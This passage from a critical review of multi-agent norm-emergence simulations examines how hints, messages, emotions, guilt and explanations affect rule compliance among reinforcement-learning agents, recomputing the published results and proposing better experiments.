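| Agents in forced quarantine | – | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Goal satisfaction | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Nest did best on every measure. About 2% of agents died in Nest, compared with about 20% in Penalty and Tell, nearly 30% in Emote and about 40% in Primitive.

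Tzeng and colleagues do not say what the "average number of infections" is an average over, but it is probably a count per agent. If it were a total for the society, Primitive would have had 41 deaths from 48 infections, a death rate many times higher than the disease's probabilities allow. On the per-agent reading, each agent in Primitive caught the disease 48 times on average, and about one infection in 118 ended in death. That fits the probabilities, which imply one death in 66 infections for agents that either stay at home or take the vaccine and one in 264 for agents that do both. In Penalty, one infection in 70 ended in death. Primitive's agents were thus less likely to die of any one infection, presumably because more of them had the vaccine, but they caught the disease three and a half times as often.

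Even without any softer reaction, quarantine halved the deaths compared with Primitive, although far fewer agents took the vaccine. Agents rarely had to be forced into quarantine, because the threat of it kept nearly all infected agents at home. Once the agents had learned, Penalty had 0.03 of them in forced quarantine at a time.

Messages worked about as well as the sanctions they replaced. Tell, which has roughly half as many sanctions as Penalty, finished within about a point of it on most measures and slightly behind on six of the eight. It is unclear whether even that small gap is real, because Tzeng and colleagues tested each society only against Nest. A designer who would rather warn people than confine them may find this encouraging, but there is no sign that messages achieve more than punishment.

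Emote, in which agents express emotions, had eight more deaths per hundred agents than Tell, with the same rate of quarantine and the same rate of softer reactions. Nest differs from Emote only in the inference that its agents draw from a cold look, yet it had 27 fewer deaths per hundred than Emote. As a plain penalty, the inferred sanction would lower the expected reward of a violation by only about 0.05. The most surprising result in the table is that such a small term nearly eliminated the disease.

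Tzeng and colleagues compared Nest with the other societies on each measure using a t-test, which estimates how easily chance could produce a difference between two averages. They report p-values below 0.001 throughout. They measured the size of each difference by Glass's Δ, which divides the difference between the averages by the standard deviation of one of the groups, and they call values of 0.8 and above large. For deaths, Δ is 3.25 against Primitive and 5.74 against Penalty. Δ is higher against Penalty, although the gap in deaths is less than half as wide, because the death rate varied less in Penalty. Dividing the gaps by Δ gives a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points in Penalty and 12 in Primitive.

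For the share of agents infected at the end, Δ against Penalty is small, at 0.25. This implies a standard deviation of nearly 10 percentage points around Penalty's average of 2.7%, so Penalty probably had long periods with almost no illness and occasional flare-ups. The differences in isolation between Nest and the other three enforcing societies are also small, with Δ from 0.29 to 0.38.

Goal satisfaction was highest in Nest (0.31) and lowest in Primitive (0.19), even though Primitive's agents cared only about reaching their goals. An infected agent that goes shopping reaches its own goal but harms the agents it infects, and when all agents do this, many die and the rest are often ill. It is unclear how goal satisfaction was scored. If a missed goal counts as −1, as it does in the rewards, agents reached their goals about 66% of the time in Nest and about 60% in Primitive. If a missed goal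 counts as 0, the figures are 31% and 19%.

### The norm of staying at home

Tzeng and colleagues report that two norms emerged by their 90% standard. One is the commitment to stay home when infected, which passed the threshold in every society except Primitive.

Primitive's 61% isolation rate is a useful baseline because its agents didn't punish, warn or frown at one another. They still had some reason to stay home, since being there suited the goal of resting and doubled the chance of recovery. Enforcement raised isolation from 61% to at least 95%, and the type of enforcement made a difference of at most four percentage points.

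Those last few percentage points may matter more than they seem to, because agents at home infect nobody. If 5% of infected agents are out in Tell and 1% in Nest, an infected agent in Tell is five times as likely to be where it can pass the disease on, and each infection it causes can lead to others. But Penalty, with 96% at home, had almost seven times as many infections as Nest. Part of that difference must come from vaccination, which halves an agent's chance of catching the disease.

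The agents also seem to have learned a wider rule than the commitment Tzeng and colleagues wrote down, which binds only agents with mild or critical symptoms. The measure of isolation covers all infected agents, including those without symptoms. Under the disease model's probabilities, an infected agent that stays at home spends at least a third of its illness without symptoms. No society could have had 95% of its infected agents at home if those without symptoms had gone out freely, so most of them must have stayed in too. Enforcement gave them a reason to, because an infected agent without symptoms looks mildly ill half the time, and others may then send it into quarantine.

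### The norm of taking the vaccine

The second norm, which Tzeng and colleagues attribute to self-interest, appeared only in Nest, where 93.6% of agents took the vaccine. They define it as a commitment that requires every living, unvaccinated agent to go to the clinic, whatever its health.

As written, the clinic norm conflicts with the first norm. An unvaccinated agent with mild symptoms is committed to being both at home and at the clinic, and the original prohibition also lists the clinic among the public places such an agent must avoid. The agents themselves avoided this conflict. In Nest, 99% of infected agents stayed at home, so nearly all of them must have gone to the clinic while healthy. Most agents did what the written norm describes at some point in their lifetimes, but generally not while they had the symptoms it specifies.

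Self-interest alone does not explain why the other societies differ. The vaccine protects an agent in Penalty just as well as one in Nest, but just over a third of Penalty's agents took it. In Primitive, which has no social reactions, 82.4% did. Only 59% of Primitive's agents were still alive, so the 82.4% must either exclude the dead or include agents that took the vaccine and died later. Vaccination was therefore more than 45 percentage points lower in Penalty, which adds quarantine to Primitive.

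The prohibition may be the reason. Since healthy agents sometimes look ill, visiting the clinic carries some risk of quarantine in the enforcing societies. An agent that learns to avoid public places for fear of punishment will also avoid the clinic, where it could get the vaccine. This would explain the low vaccination rates in Penalty, Tell and Emote, but not the rate in Nest. Agents in Nest face the same prohibition and the same 20% rate of sanctions as those in Tell and Emote, and a hint at the clinic ought to discourage them slightly more.

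Tzeng and colleagues suggest that isolation and vaccination partly replace each other. In societies with little vaccination, they write, agents learn that isolating is commendable and that a short-term compromise helps them avoid major penalties. Primitive and Penalty fit that description, since one had high vaccination and low isolation and the other had the reverse. Nest had the highest levels of both vaccination and isolation.

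### What Tzeng and colleagues concluded

Before the experiment, the researchers hypothesized that societies with hints would control the disease better and isolate more, and that Nest's agents would satisfy more of their goals. They conclude that agents which communicate through hints and respond to normative information "converge to norms faster" than agents which respond only to hard sanctions or explicit messages. They also conclude that societies with hints comply more reliably once a norm has formed, and that Nest's agents avoid infection and are more satisfied while receiving only an equivalent amount of information.

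The figures support these conclusions for Nest's final state, but less well for hints in general. Tzeng and colleagues also count Emote as a society with hints, and write that its agents isolate more readily than those in Penalty and Tell. But in their results, Emote has 95% of infected agents at home, the same as Tell and one point below Penalty, and more deaths than either. The paper's subtitle, "Faster Emergence, Happier Agents", refers to speed, which they show in plots of isolation over time without stating at which step each society passed 90%.

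The researchers name two simplifying assumptions as limits: agents can always infer what another agent's communication means, and all communication is honest. They acknowledge that either assumption may fail in some cases, but argue that both suit the settings they have in mind, because people would expect an AI system to be honest with them and someone who needs special care will communicate real needs. The first assumption removes much of the difference between a hint and a message. In the simulation, Becka would always understand David's coldness, and the chance of misreading it is represented only by a lower certainty weight.

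In Nest, every cold look carries the same penalty, no matter who gives it or how strongly they feel. The paper proposes future work on agents with different personalities and values, and with emotions that vary in strength.

Nobody appears to have repeated or extended the experiment. The later titles in Tzeng's list of *Peer-Reviewed Conference/Workshop Papers*, which runs to October 2025, concern human values and how agents justify their decisions. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), a paper on tracing harmful norms in large networks of agents, credits Tzeng and colleagues with showing that both tells and hints enforce norms faster than sanctions alone. Tzeng and colleagues make that claim for both in their introduction, but only for hints in their summary of findings, and Tell's final results are no better than Penalty's.

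## Does the outbreak experiment show that hints work best?

Nest had the fewest deaths and the most satisfied agents, and Tzeng and colleagues credit its hints. But hints were not the only difference. Nest's agents also faced larger penalties than Tell's and had feelings that Tell's agents lacked, and earlier results from the same project point to a different ingredient as the cause. The experiment does show that Nest's mixture of quarantine, disapproval, guilt and inferred threat controlled a simulated disease better than four other arrangements, but it is much less clear whether the hints were responsible.

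### The size of the penalties

In the published experiment, agents in every society except Primitive get reactions equally often, but the reactions differ in size. In the slides for her August 2023 defence, Tzeng had balanced size too. The quarantine rate was 38% in Penalty and 20% in the other enforcing societies, which left the others 0.18 short in expected penalty. She made up the shortfall with messages at 36%, expressed emotions at 12%, or full hints at 10%. These rates make sense if a message weighs 0.5, an expressed emotion 1.5 and a full hint 1.8, because 0.36 × 0.5, 0.12 × 1.5 and 0.10 × 1.8 all equal 0.18.

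The published table of rates appears to give the same weights: 0.5 for a message, "1 + 0.5" for an emotion, and a further 0.3 for the sanction that a Nest agent infers. But all three softer signals now have a rate of 18%, so the expected penalties are no longer equal.

| Society | Expected penalty, if an emotion weighs 1.5 | Expected penalty, if an emotion weighs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.38 | 0.38 |
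| Tell | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Emote | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Nest | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The paper doesn't report these totals. They are calculated from its rates and weights, and they depend on what "1 + 0.5" means. The August arithmetic works only if an emotion weighs 1.5. But the expression could mean 1 for a quarantine order and 0.5 for an emotion. That would match the paper's list of rewards, which gives a penalty of 0.5 for another agent's disapproval. The right-hand column uses this second reading.

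Nest's agents faced a larger expected penalty than Tell's on either reading, by about 80% or about 20%, so the experiment doesn't compare hints with messages on equal terms. The comparison of hints with punishment depends on the reading. If an emotion weighs 1.5, Nest's agents faced heavier punishment for violations than Penalty's, and their success is no evidence for a "soft touch". If an emotion weighs 0.5, Nest's agents did better than Penalty's with slightly less punishment, as Tzeng and colleagues claim.

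The size of the penalties cannot be the whole explanation, though. With emotions at 1.5, Emote had the second-largest expected penalty but the worst results of the four, so something other than the total penalty must explain the difference between Emote and Nest.

Tzeng and colleagues answer doubts about their settings with the general claim that the trends in their results stay the same when the parameters change. They don't list which parameters they varied or give the results. The August slides provide one such test, using different signal rates, and the trends only partly held.

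### What a hint contains

David's coldness gives a Nest agent an immediate penalty of 0.5, may come with guilt, and suggests possible quarantine, whereas Charlie's warning to a Tell agent only suggests possible quarantine. In the café story, a plain warning would probably embarrass Becka at least as much as a cold look. The simulation excludes that embarrassment by design, since only the Emote and Nest societies have an emotional component, according to Tzeng's summary.

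Of the mechanisms Nest combines, guilt may have the largest effect. For an infected agent that wants to shop, going out is worth 2 points more than staying in if the agent has no emotions, but only 1 point more once guilt and satisfaction count. If agents feel guilt at every violation, this halves the incentive to go out before anyone notices the violation. Quarantine at a 20% rate reduces the incentive by another 0.2 points, and the sanction inferred from a hint reduces it by about 0.05. Because guilt comes from the agent itself and not from communication, any contribution it made to Nest's results isn't evidence in favour of hints.

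Tzeng and colleagues could answer that the inference must have made the difference, because Emote's agents had the same guilt and disapproval but did badly. Arranging the societies with 20% quarantine by what else they contain helps to check this. The figures are shares of healthy agents.

| | No inferred sanction | Inferred sanction |
|---|---|---|
| No emotions | not run | Tell, 76.3% |
| Emotions | Emote, 67.1% | Nest, 97.5% |

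The experiment has no society with quarantine at 20% and nothing else. Penalty cannot serve as this baseline because its quarantine rate is nearly twice as high. Without the baseline, the other three figures fit quite different explanations. If 46% of agents in the missing society would have been healthy, about the same as in Primitive, then inferred sanctions add 30 percentage points, emotions add 21, and Nest gains almost exactly the sum of the two. If the figure would have been 78%, as in Penalty, then messages achieve nothing, emotions do harm, and only the combination helps.

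The death rates make it less likely that the ingredients' effects simply add up, since that would require 48% of agents to die in the missing society, more than the 41% who died with no enforcement. The ingredients may well strengthen each other, but nobody has run the missing society to test this. Even then, the comparison would be imperfect, because the inferred sanction has a weight of 0.5 in Tell and 0.3 in Nest.

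### The results of August 2023

In the slides, Tzeng also reports results for the societies as she had balanced them then. She calls the society with expressed emotions but no shaping reward "Hint". Its nearest published counterpart is Emote.

| Society | Rate of softer signal | Healthy | Dead | Vaccinated | Goal satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, August | 36% | 65.1% | 30.7% | 37.4% | 0.227 |
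| Messages, published | 18% | 76.3% | 20.8% | 35.3% | 0.26 |
| Emotions without shaping, August | 12% | 96.6% | 3.0% | 11.2% | 0.321 |
| Emotions without shaping, published | 18% | 67.1% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 0.23 |
| Emotions with shaping, August | 10% | 98.8% | 1.1% | 98.7% | 0.311 |
| Emotions with shaping, published | 18% | 97.5% | 2.1% | 93.6% | 0.31 |

The two sets of results lead to opposite conclusions about what makes a hint effective. In August, a cold look kept nearly everyone alive even when the agent inferred nothing from it, and the inference raised the share of healthy agents by only two percentage points. In the published results, the inference raises that share by 30 points, and the cold look without it does worse than quarantine alone. The August agents without shaping also reached more of their goals than those in the full model, which conflicts with the "happier agents" of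 the paper's subtitle. The effect size was about 1, which is large on the scale that Tzeng and colleagues use.

Death rates in the emotion-only society rose almost tenfold between the two versions, although disapproval became more frequent. In the society that uses messages, messages became half as frequent and deaths fell by a third. In all three societies that use a softer signal, the version with more of that signal had more deaths. The figures for Primitive and Penalty barely changed. Tzeng submitted the finished dissertation, with the new rates and results, on 5 October 2023, two months after the defence. The paper does not mention the August figures, and nothing in the published account explains the difference.

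Nest came first on health in both versions and Primitive came last, which supports the claim that the trends are stable. But the societies in between changed order, and identifying which ingredient matters depends on comparing those societies.

The August figures also show that a population can control this disease almost without the vaccine. Agents in the emotion-only society caught the disease about twice each on average, though only 11% took the vaccine. In Penalty, 37% took it, but agents caught the disease 14 times each on average. Slightly more than 99% of infected agents in the emotion-only society stayed at home, compared with about 96% in Penalty, so those last few percentage points of isolation can prevent most infections by themselves.

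The published paper contains a related puzzle. Its text and its table of results disagree about Emote:

- A figure caption credits Emote with fewer infected and dead agents than the other baselines, and more healthy ones. In the table, Emote is worse than Penalty and Tell on all three measures.
- The text calls the difference between Nest and Emote in infected agents negligible. The table gives an effect size of 0.30, which is small on the paper's own scale and larger than the 0.25 for Penalty.
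- The text calls the difference in goal satisfaction small for Emote and large for the rest. The table gives 3.67 for Emote, the largest of the four.
- The summary of findings puts Emote's compliance above that of Penalty and Tell, which the table contradicts.

The text on infections, deaths and isolation matches the August slides much better than it matches the table printed beside it. The claim that hints in general speed up norms relies on both Emote and Nest, but if the table is right, only one of these two societies that use hints succeeded.

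The reported p-values also seem too small. Tzeng and colleagues averaged over 20 runs per society and report p-values below 0.001 for every comparison, including those with an effect size of about 0.25. With 20 runs, an effect of that size gives a t-value of at most 0.25 × √20, or 1.12, and chance alone would produce one that large more than a quarter of the time. Reaching 0.001 would take about 180 runs. The test probably counted successive steps within a run as separate observations, although a society changes little from one step to the next. Nest's lead in deaths is so wide that it might still be significant if each run counted as one observation. But the paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs, which is the figure most needed after the change in Emote.

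### What passing 90% means

Even if Nest's advantage is real and due to hints, it is an advantage in getting agents to comply with a rule that the designers supplied.

The agents also had no need to converge, because they shared one set of learned values. Tzeng and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Gupta and others for this method. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) cites the same paper as an example of enforcing parameter sharing "so all agents follow a single policy". Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, note that agents in fully shared designs often end up behaving alike. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) makes the stronger claim that sharing makes agents behave identically if they have the same observations and available actions.

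Sharing one table is convenient for most purposes, but here it affects what the experiment measures. Apart from random exploration, agents that share a table act alike in the same circumstances from the first step, whether or not anyone sends a signal. Even Primitive's agents would all do the same thing when infected and wanting to rest. The figures of 95% and 99% for infected agents at home therefore measure how often the society's single policy chooses home, not how far separate learners agree. The shared table also largely removes the old problem of many agents adapting to one another at once.

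Every agent in the experiment learns from every signal. Tzeng and colleagues defend this sharing as an efficient use of data and a way to represent bystanders, but it means the experiment can't show whether agents learn more from public signals than from private ones.

The evidence for faster emergence is weak because the paper doesn't state when each society passed 90%. It says the isolation norm emerged fastest in Nest, but the figure it gives there, 0.99, is the share of infected agents at home after the society had settled. A society can end up with higher compliance without getting there sooner. The plots show curves over time, but their horizontal axis covers the steps of one simulated world, and the agents trained for fifty times that long. If the curves come from agents that had finished training, they show how quickly a trained population contains an outbreak, not how quickly it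 learned the norm.

All signals in the simulation are also honest, which favours hints in particular. An agent that wanted the café to itself could act coldly towards a healthy rival, who would have no stated rule to dispute. If the agent gave a false warning instead, it would have to name the offence, and the rival could check the claim.

### Why did so few punished agents take the vaccine?

The most likely reason vaccination fell from 82% in Primitive to 37% in Penalty is that a healthy agent can be quarantined at the clinic if it looks ill. Nobody has tested this hypothesis.

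Agents must have avoided the clinic almost completely. If one visit is enough, an agent with a one in 100 chance of entering the clinic at each step would almost certainly be vaccinated by step 1,500. Yet 63% of agents were still unvaccinated then, so either the average agent's chance of going must have been about one in 3,300 per step, or some agents went early and the rest never did.

The risk of a false alarm could deter agents so thoroughly only if the clinic is crowded enough. In Penalty, a healthy visitor looks ill to a given observer 20% of the time, and an observer who sees an apparent violation reacts 38% of the time, so each observer adds a 7.6% risk of quarantine. An agent that wants the vaccine scores 2 points more for reaching its goal than for missing it, so the immediate penalty of 1 would outweigh the benefit of the trip only with 27 or more observers present. But quarantine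 also confines the agent for a few steps. If it loses three steps in which it would otherwise have reached its goals, six observers are enough. In a town of 100 agents, a clinic could easily have six other visitors, at least early on.

Two of the results fit this explanation badly. Tell has about half as much quarantine as Penalty, so its agents should have had less to fear at the clinic, yet slightly fewer of them took the vaccine. The explanation also doesn't explain Nest's 94%. The August results are even harder to explain this way, because there the inferred sanction is the difference between a society with 11% vaccination and one with 99%. The printed shaping formula has a misplaced certainty weight that would reward visits to forbidden places, but this doesn't account for the results either, because it would favour the clinic at least as much in Tell, where vaccination stayed low.

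Removing the clinic from Penalty's list of forbidden places would test the hypothesis, as would letting observers recognise healthy agents without error. If fear of a false alarm keeps agents away from the clinic, either change should bring vaccination most of the way back to Primitive's 82%. If vaccination stays near 37%, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in how agents acquire their goals. The result would also affect the main comparison, since part of Nest's lead in health may come from a badly drafted rule that held the other societies back.

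### An experiment that would separate the channels

To find out what a hint contributes, an experimenter would need a factorial design, which tests every combination of the hint's components switched on and off.

| Component | Settings |
|---|---|
| Quarantine | none, or at a 20% rate |
| Information about a possible sanction | none, a message, or a hint |
| Immediate disapproval from others | none, or a loss of 0.5 |
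| Guilt and satisfaction | absent, or present |

These settings combine to give 24 societies. Four of them are Primitive, Tell, Emote and Nest. Penalty is not included because it has a higher rate of quarantine. The other 20 include societies where Charlie gives a warning coldly, where a hint carries no unpleasantness, and where agents feel guilt although nobody shows disapproval. The half without quarantine would show whether agents keep heeding a threat that nobody carries out.

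The messages and hints in this design should also differ as real ones do. An experimenter could let the receiver misread a hint, instead of relying on a lower certainty weight to represent its vagueness. Becka might sometimes blame David's coldness on her choice of table and sometimes on her sniffling, so she would learn the wrong lesson from some of his looks. The certainty weight should multiply both potentials in the shaping formula, so that the information speeds up learning without acting as a reward or penalty.

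Tzeng equalised the penalties at a single level in August, but the result still depends on the weights she chose. It would be better to run each channel at several rates, say from 5% to 40%, and plot deaths against the total expected penalty. If the points for sanctions, messages and hints fall along one curve, only the amount of penalty matters. The results would support the paper's conclusion if the points for hints lay clearly below the others, with fewer deaths for the same amount of penalty.

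The agents would need either separate tables or an identifier in each agent's observations, so that the common policy can treat them differently. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* describes the second option, which takes fewer resources. The experimenter should record the training step at which each run passes 90% and treat whole runs as the units of comparison.

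An outbreak simulation could also control for the supplied rule by adding a pointless rule, such as avoiding the park on every third step, that only some agents know at the start. The idea comes from *NormGym* (2026), a test bed in which a newcomer joins a community with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm. Infected agents have their own reasons to stay at home, as Primitive's 61% shows, but agents would have no reason to follow the pointless rule except other agents' reactions. Compliance with it would therefore measure the effect of the signals alone.

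Running each society twenty times would take 480 runs, before varying any rates, compared with 100 in the published experiment. Tzeng lists the hardware for her simulations as a computer with 32 GB of memory and a consumer graphics card, so the number of runs is manageable. Giving each agent a separate table would take more computing, because each agent would learn only from its own experience and might need up to a hundred times as many steps. The natural first step is to run the society missing from the published comparison, with quarantine at 20% and no other reaction. The code is public, and adding that society should take little more than changing the signal rates.

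## Do expressed emotions and explanations help norms form in other simulations?

Three years before the outbreak paper, the same researchers tested expressed emotion in a simpler setting, a queue outside a grocery shop. *Noe* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2021) simulates 400 agents that move between their homes and the shop. An agent loses one point of health at every step and dies when it has none left. Food restores health but goes off after 15 steps, so agents have to keep coming back. The shop serves eight agents per step. The others wait in line outside, where each can either keep its place or push in ahead of another agent.

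In a simulation by Tzeng and colleagues, agents that see someone jump a queue get angry, and their anger makes the queue-jumper feel ashamed or guilty. Agents that wait their turn get approval. Tzeng and colleagues modelled these reactions on a 1986 experiment by the psychologist Stanley Milgram and colleagues on how people respond to queue-jumpers. An agent gets +1 for compliance and positive emotions, −1 for violation and negative emotions, and −500 for dying. Each emotion lasts two steps, and the emotions of several onlookers add up.

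The four societies differ in what their agents consider before they jump the queue. The figures are averages over ten runs of 3,000 steps.

| Society | When its agents jump the queue | Norm kept | Deaths | Wait (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Never | Always | 55.3 | 8.95 |
| Anarchy | Whenever they cannot get food | 22% | 81.6 | 5.45 |
| Sanctioning | Depending on past rewards and penalties | 88% | 169.3 | 2.55 |
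| Noe | Depending also on emotions and likely consequences | 99% | 54.0 | 8.95 |

The Noe society was complying after about 100 steps, and the Sanctioning society after about 1,500. Noe's agents thus behaved almost exactly like those in the Obedient society, which cannot break the rule. Tzeng and colleagues report that even the small difference in deaths between Noe and Obedient is statistically significant, but an effect of that size (0.65) would not reach the usual 5% level with ten runs.

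### Why the shortest queue had the most deaths

The short waits in the Sanctioning society probably follow from its deaths. The shop can provide eight servings per step, so if it is never idle, it can serve each of the Noe society's 346 survivors once in about 43 steps. They spend 9 of those steps in line, which leaves 34 between visits. If agents in the Anarchy society also stay away for 34 steps, its 318 survivors should wait about 5.5 steps, and they do wait 5.45. The Sanctioning society's 231 survivors would need fewer than seven servings per step, so a line forms only when several agents happen to arrive together. Waiting time in this simulation therefore seems to depend on how many agents survive, and hardly at all on whether they queue fairly. Tzeng and colleagues had chosen waiting time as their measure of a good social experience, and the Sanctioning society scored best on it despite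 having the most deaths.

The deaths are harder to explain. About 55 agents die even when nobody pushes in, presumably because the shop cannot feed 400. Tzeng and colleagues give two reasons for the other hundred or so deaths in the Sanctioning society. Its agents ignore the severe consequences that jumping the queue can have for others, and those that learn the norm slowly take advantage of those that learn it quickly, so compliant agents die in line. This would explain why twice as many agents died under a half-established norm as under no norm. Agents that have learned to wait repeatedly lose their places to the few that still push in, whereas no agent is always at the back if everyone pushes in. Tzeng and colleagues do not report which agents died, so the explanation remains untested.

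It is also unclear how much of Noe's success comes from emotion. Noe's agents respond to emotions and estimate the consequences of an act before choosing it, while the Sanctioning agents do neither. Nobody ran a society with only one of these abilities. Foresight might even work against the norm in some cases. An agent loses 500 if it dies but only 1 if one neighbour gets angry, so a starving agent that looks ahead has a strong reason to push in.

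Each agent in Noe estimates the result of every available action from its beliefs, its current intention and the norms in force, multiplies the estimate by a factor for the emotions around it, and takes the action with the highest product. Tzeng and colleagues describe the Sanctioning agents as learning from experience, and their compliance does rise over time, but the paper gives no formula for how any agent revises its estimates. The study is therefore weak evidence about how reinforcement learners respond to anger. When Tzeng and colleagues later tested expressed emotions with Q-learners, in the Emote society of the outbreak simulation, more agents died than under quarantine alone.

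### Guilt without an onlooker

In both simulations, an offender's guilt occurs alongside other agents' disapproval. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, studied guilt by itself in two agents that learn through Proximal Policy Optimization, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a policy in small steps. The agents take turns choosing between a sure payoff and an even gamble, and each choice applies to both of them. If a gamble pays the partner less than its average payout, the chooser loses the shortfall multiplied by a guilt weight. Mehta and Shah derived the weight, 1.118, from the happiness ratings of 40 people who had played a similar game. It represents how much further happiness fell when a partner's bad result came from the person's own choice rather than the partner's.

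Agents without guilt chose the sure payoff 10% of the time. Agents with the human-derived guilt weight chose it 46% of the time, close to the human players' 48%. Guilt lowered the agents' combined return from 22.7 to 18.4, though that total may include the guilt penalty itself. Mehta and Shah trained each version only once, and the weight estimated from the human data was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.44). Still, the result shows that an internal penalty can change what reinforcement learners do when nobody reacts to them, which makes it more plausible that guilt contributed to Nest's success in the outbreak.

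### Revealing the circumstances

In the queue and outbreak simulations, onlookers send signals to rule-breakers, but a rule-breaker could also reply. Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context*, simulated programs that decide whether their owners' phones should ring. Some of the norms conflict: for instance, one should answer calls from family and ignore calls during a meeting. An agent that lets the phone ring for a family call during a meeting breaks the second norm, and its neighbours, who cannot see who is calling, cannot tell that it was following the first.

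In the system that Ajmeri and colleagues call Poros, a call leads to the following steps.

1. The agent fits a linear regression to its record of past calls. From this it predicts whether ringing or silence will give the better combined payoff to its owner, the caller and the neighbours.
2. It acts, then tells the neighbours who is calling and whether the call is urgent. It tells the caller where its owner is and who else is there.
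3. Each of them works out what it would have done in those circumstances, and sanctions the agent only if the answer differs from what the agent did.
4. The agents add the episode to their records, so the next prediction takes it into account.

Ajmeri and colleagues compared Poros with two baselines. Fixed agents follow a list of norms and choose at random when two conflict. Sanctioning agents learn from past sanctions, but their neighbours and callers always judge them by the fixed list. In a population of 1,000, the average payoff per call (which the paper calls social experience) was 0.56 for Fixed agents, 1.21 for Sanctioning agents and 2.19 for Poros. Others judged 53%, 64% and 83% of their acts compliant, respectively. The benefit was much smaller in a society whose agents cared more about their neighbours than about themselves. Agents there ignored calls they should have answered,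 and payoffs fell below zero whether or not agents shared their circumstances.

Part of the gain comes from the scoring. When a phone rings in a library, a neighbour loses 1 point among Fixed or Sanctioning agents, but among Poros agents it gains 1 if it would also have let the phone ring. Some adjustment is reasonable, since people mind an interruption less when they know the reason for it, but the phone is just as loud. Because the payoff table alone can change one neighbour's score by 2 points, the rise from 1.21 to 2.19 cannot show how much better the agents' decisions became.

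The main drawback of explaining is the loss of privacy. Poros agents always reveal their circumstances, so everybody in the meeting hears about the urgent call from a relative. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge this as a threat and say that an agent should ideally weigh the privacy it loses by explaining against the sanction it would face for keeping quiet.

### Giving the rule as the reason

An agent can also justify itself by stating the rule it followed, without listing all its circumstances. *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022) uses the ringing-phone simulation again, with agents that write their own norms as if-then rules, such as "if the call is urgent, ring".

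Each agent starts with no rules and makes some up at random as situations arise. Every rule carries a predicted reward, p, and a fitness that reflects how accurate its predictions have been. When a call comes in, the agent collects the rules whose conditions hold, adds up their predictions weighted by fitness, and takes the action with the higher total. After receiving a reward r, it corrects the rules that recommended the action:

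p ← p + β(r − p)

This is the Q-learning update without the term for the next state, with β as the learning rate. A genetic algorithm creates more rules by picking two fit rules as parents, swapping conditions between them, and randomly adding or dropping a condition. A general rule replaces a more specific one when the general rule's predictions are less error-prone.

The explanation consists of the rules that supported the action. Suppose Becka's phone rings in a meeting because her agent has rules to ring for urgent calls and for family. A colleague's agent has a rule to ring for urgent calls but none about family, so it considers only the urgency. It then weighs "ring if urgent" against "stay silent in meetings". If it favors ringing, it accepts the explanation and does not sanction Becka's agent. Otherwise it rejects the explanation and sanctions her agent, which lowers the value of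 the rules that her agent relied on.

Agrawal and colleagues ran each society eight times for 10,000 steps. The table shows their results for agents that weigh everyone's payoff equally, alongside results from the large, densely connected population in the 2018 study.

| | Fixed norms | Learning from sanctions only | Learning with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajmeri and colleagues: payoff | 0.56 | 1.21 | 2.19 |
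| Ajmeri and colleagues: acts judged compliant | 52.7% | 63.5% | 83.2% |
| Agrawal and colleagues: payoff | 0.68 | 1.21 | 1.94 |
| Agrawal and colleagues: acts judged compliant | 27.1% | 55.7% | 88.8% |

Unlike the 2018 study, this one lists the norms that more than 90% of agents adopted. Without explanations, agents settled on six conditional rules: ring for urgent calls, for colleagues, for family, for friends, at home, and in an emergency room. Surprisingly, with explanations they settled on a single rule, "always ring", which applies even in libraries and meetings.

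This follows from the payoffs, for example when a friend calls casually while the owner is in a library with one other person. Without explanations, ringing is worth 0.5 to the owner, 0.5 to the caller and −1 to the neighbour, a total of 0. Silence is worth 0, −0.5 and 1, a total of 0.5, so silence is better. With explanations, the neighbour scores 1 whenever the agent does what the neighbour would have done. Once the neighbours think the phone should ring, ringing totals 2 and silence −1.5. Agreeing on silence would total only 0.5, so the population does best by agreeing to ring.

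The broad rule is not the best one available under this scoring. If the phone rings for a casual call from a stranger, the owner loses 1.5 and the total payoff in the library is 0. If everyone agreed to ignore such calls, the total would be 2. Agrawal and colleagues note that the owner can do badly in this case, yet more than 91% of agents adopted the rule. Only selfish agents, who disregard everyone else's payoff, kept the exception for casual calls from strangers after learning with explanations. They reached the same two norms without explanations.

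### Choosing which reasons to give

*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) presents Exanna, a system in which agents choose which reasons to give for what they do. For example, someone who isn't wearing a mask at the office might say that the building is safe, or that masks give her eczema. The first reason may be enough for a colleague who cares about health, and it keeps her skin condition private. The paper simulates 200 agents who meet at homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital during a pandemic. Half value only health and half value only freedom, which here means acting on their own preference about masks.

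Exanna's agents learn if-then rules by the same method as Agrawal and colleagues' agents. After deciding whether to wear a mask, an agent gathers the rules that support its decision. It removes any private facts that relate to neither its own values nor the observer's, and gives the rest as its rationale. The observer adds the rationale to its beliefs, works out what it would have done itself, and accepts the rationale if the answer matches the agent's behaviour. Acceptance brings a reward and rejection brings a penalty of the same size, which ranges from 0.25 between strangers to 1 within a family.

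Agents in the two baselines reveal more. Share-All agents disclose their full circumstances, much as Poros agents do, and Share-Rules agents give their complete rules.

| | Share-All | Share-Rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Average payoff | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private information withheld | 0% | about 0% | 25% |
| Deviation from own goal (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

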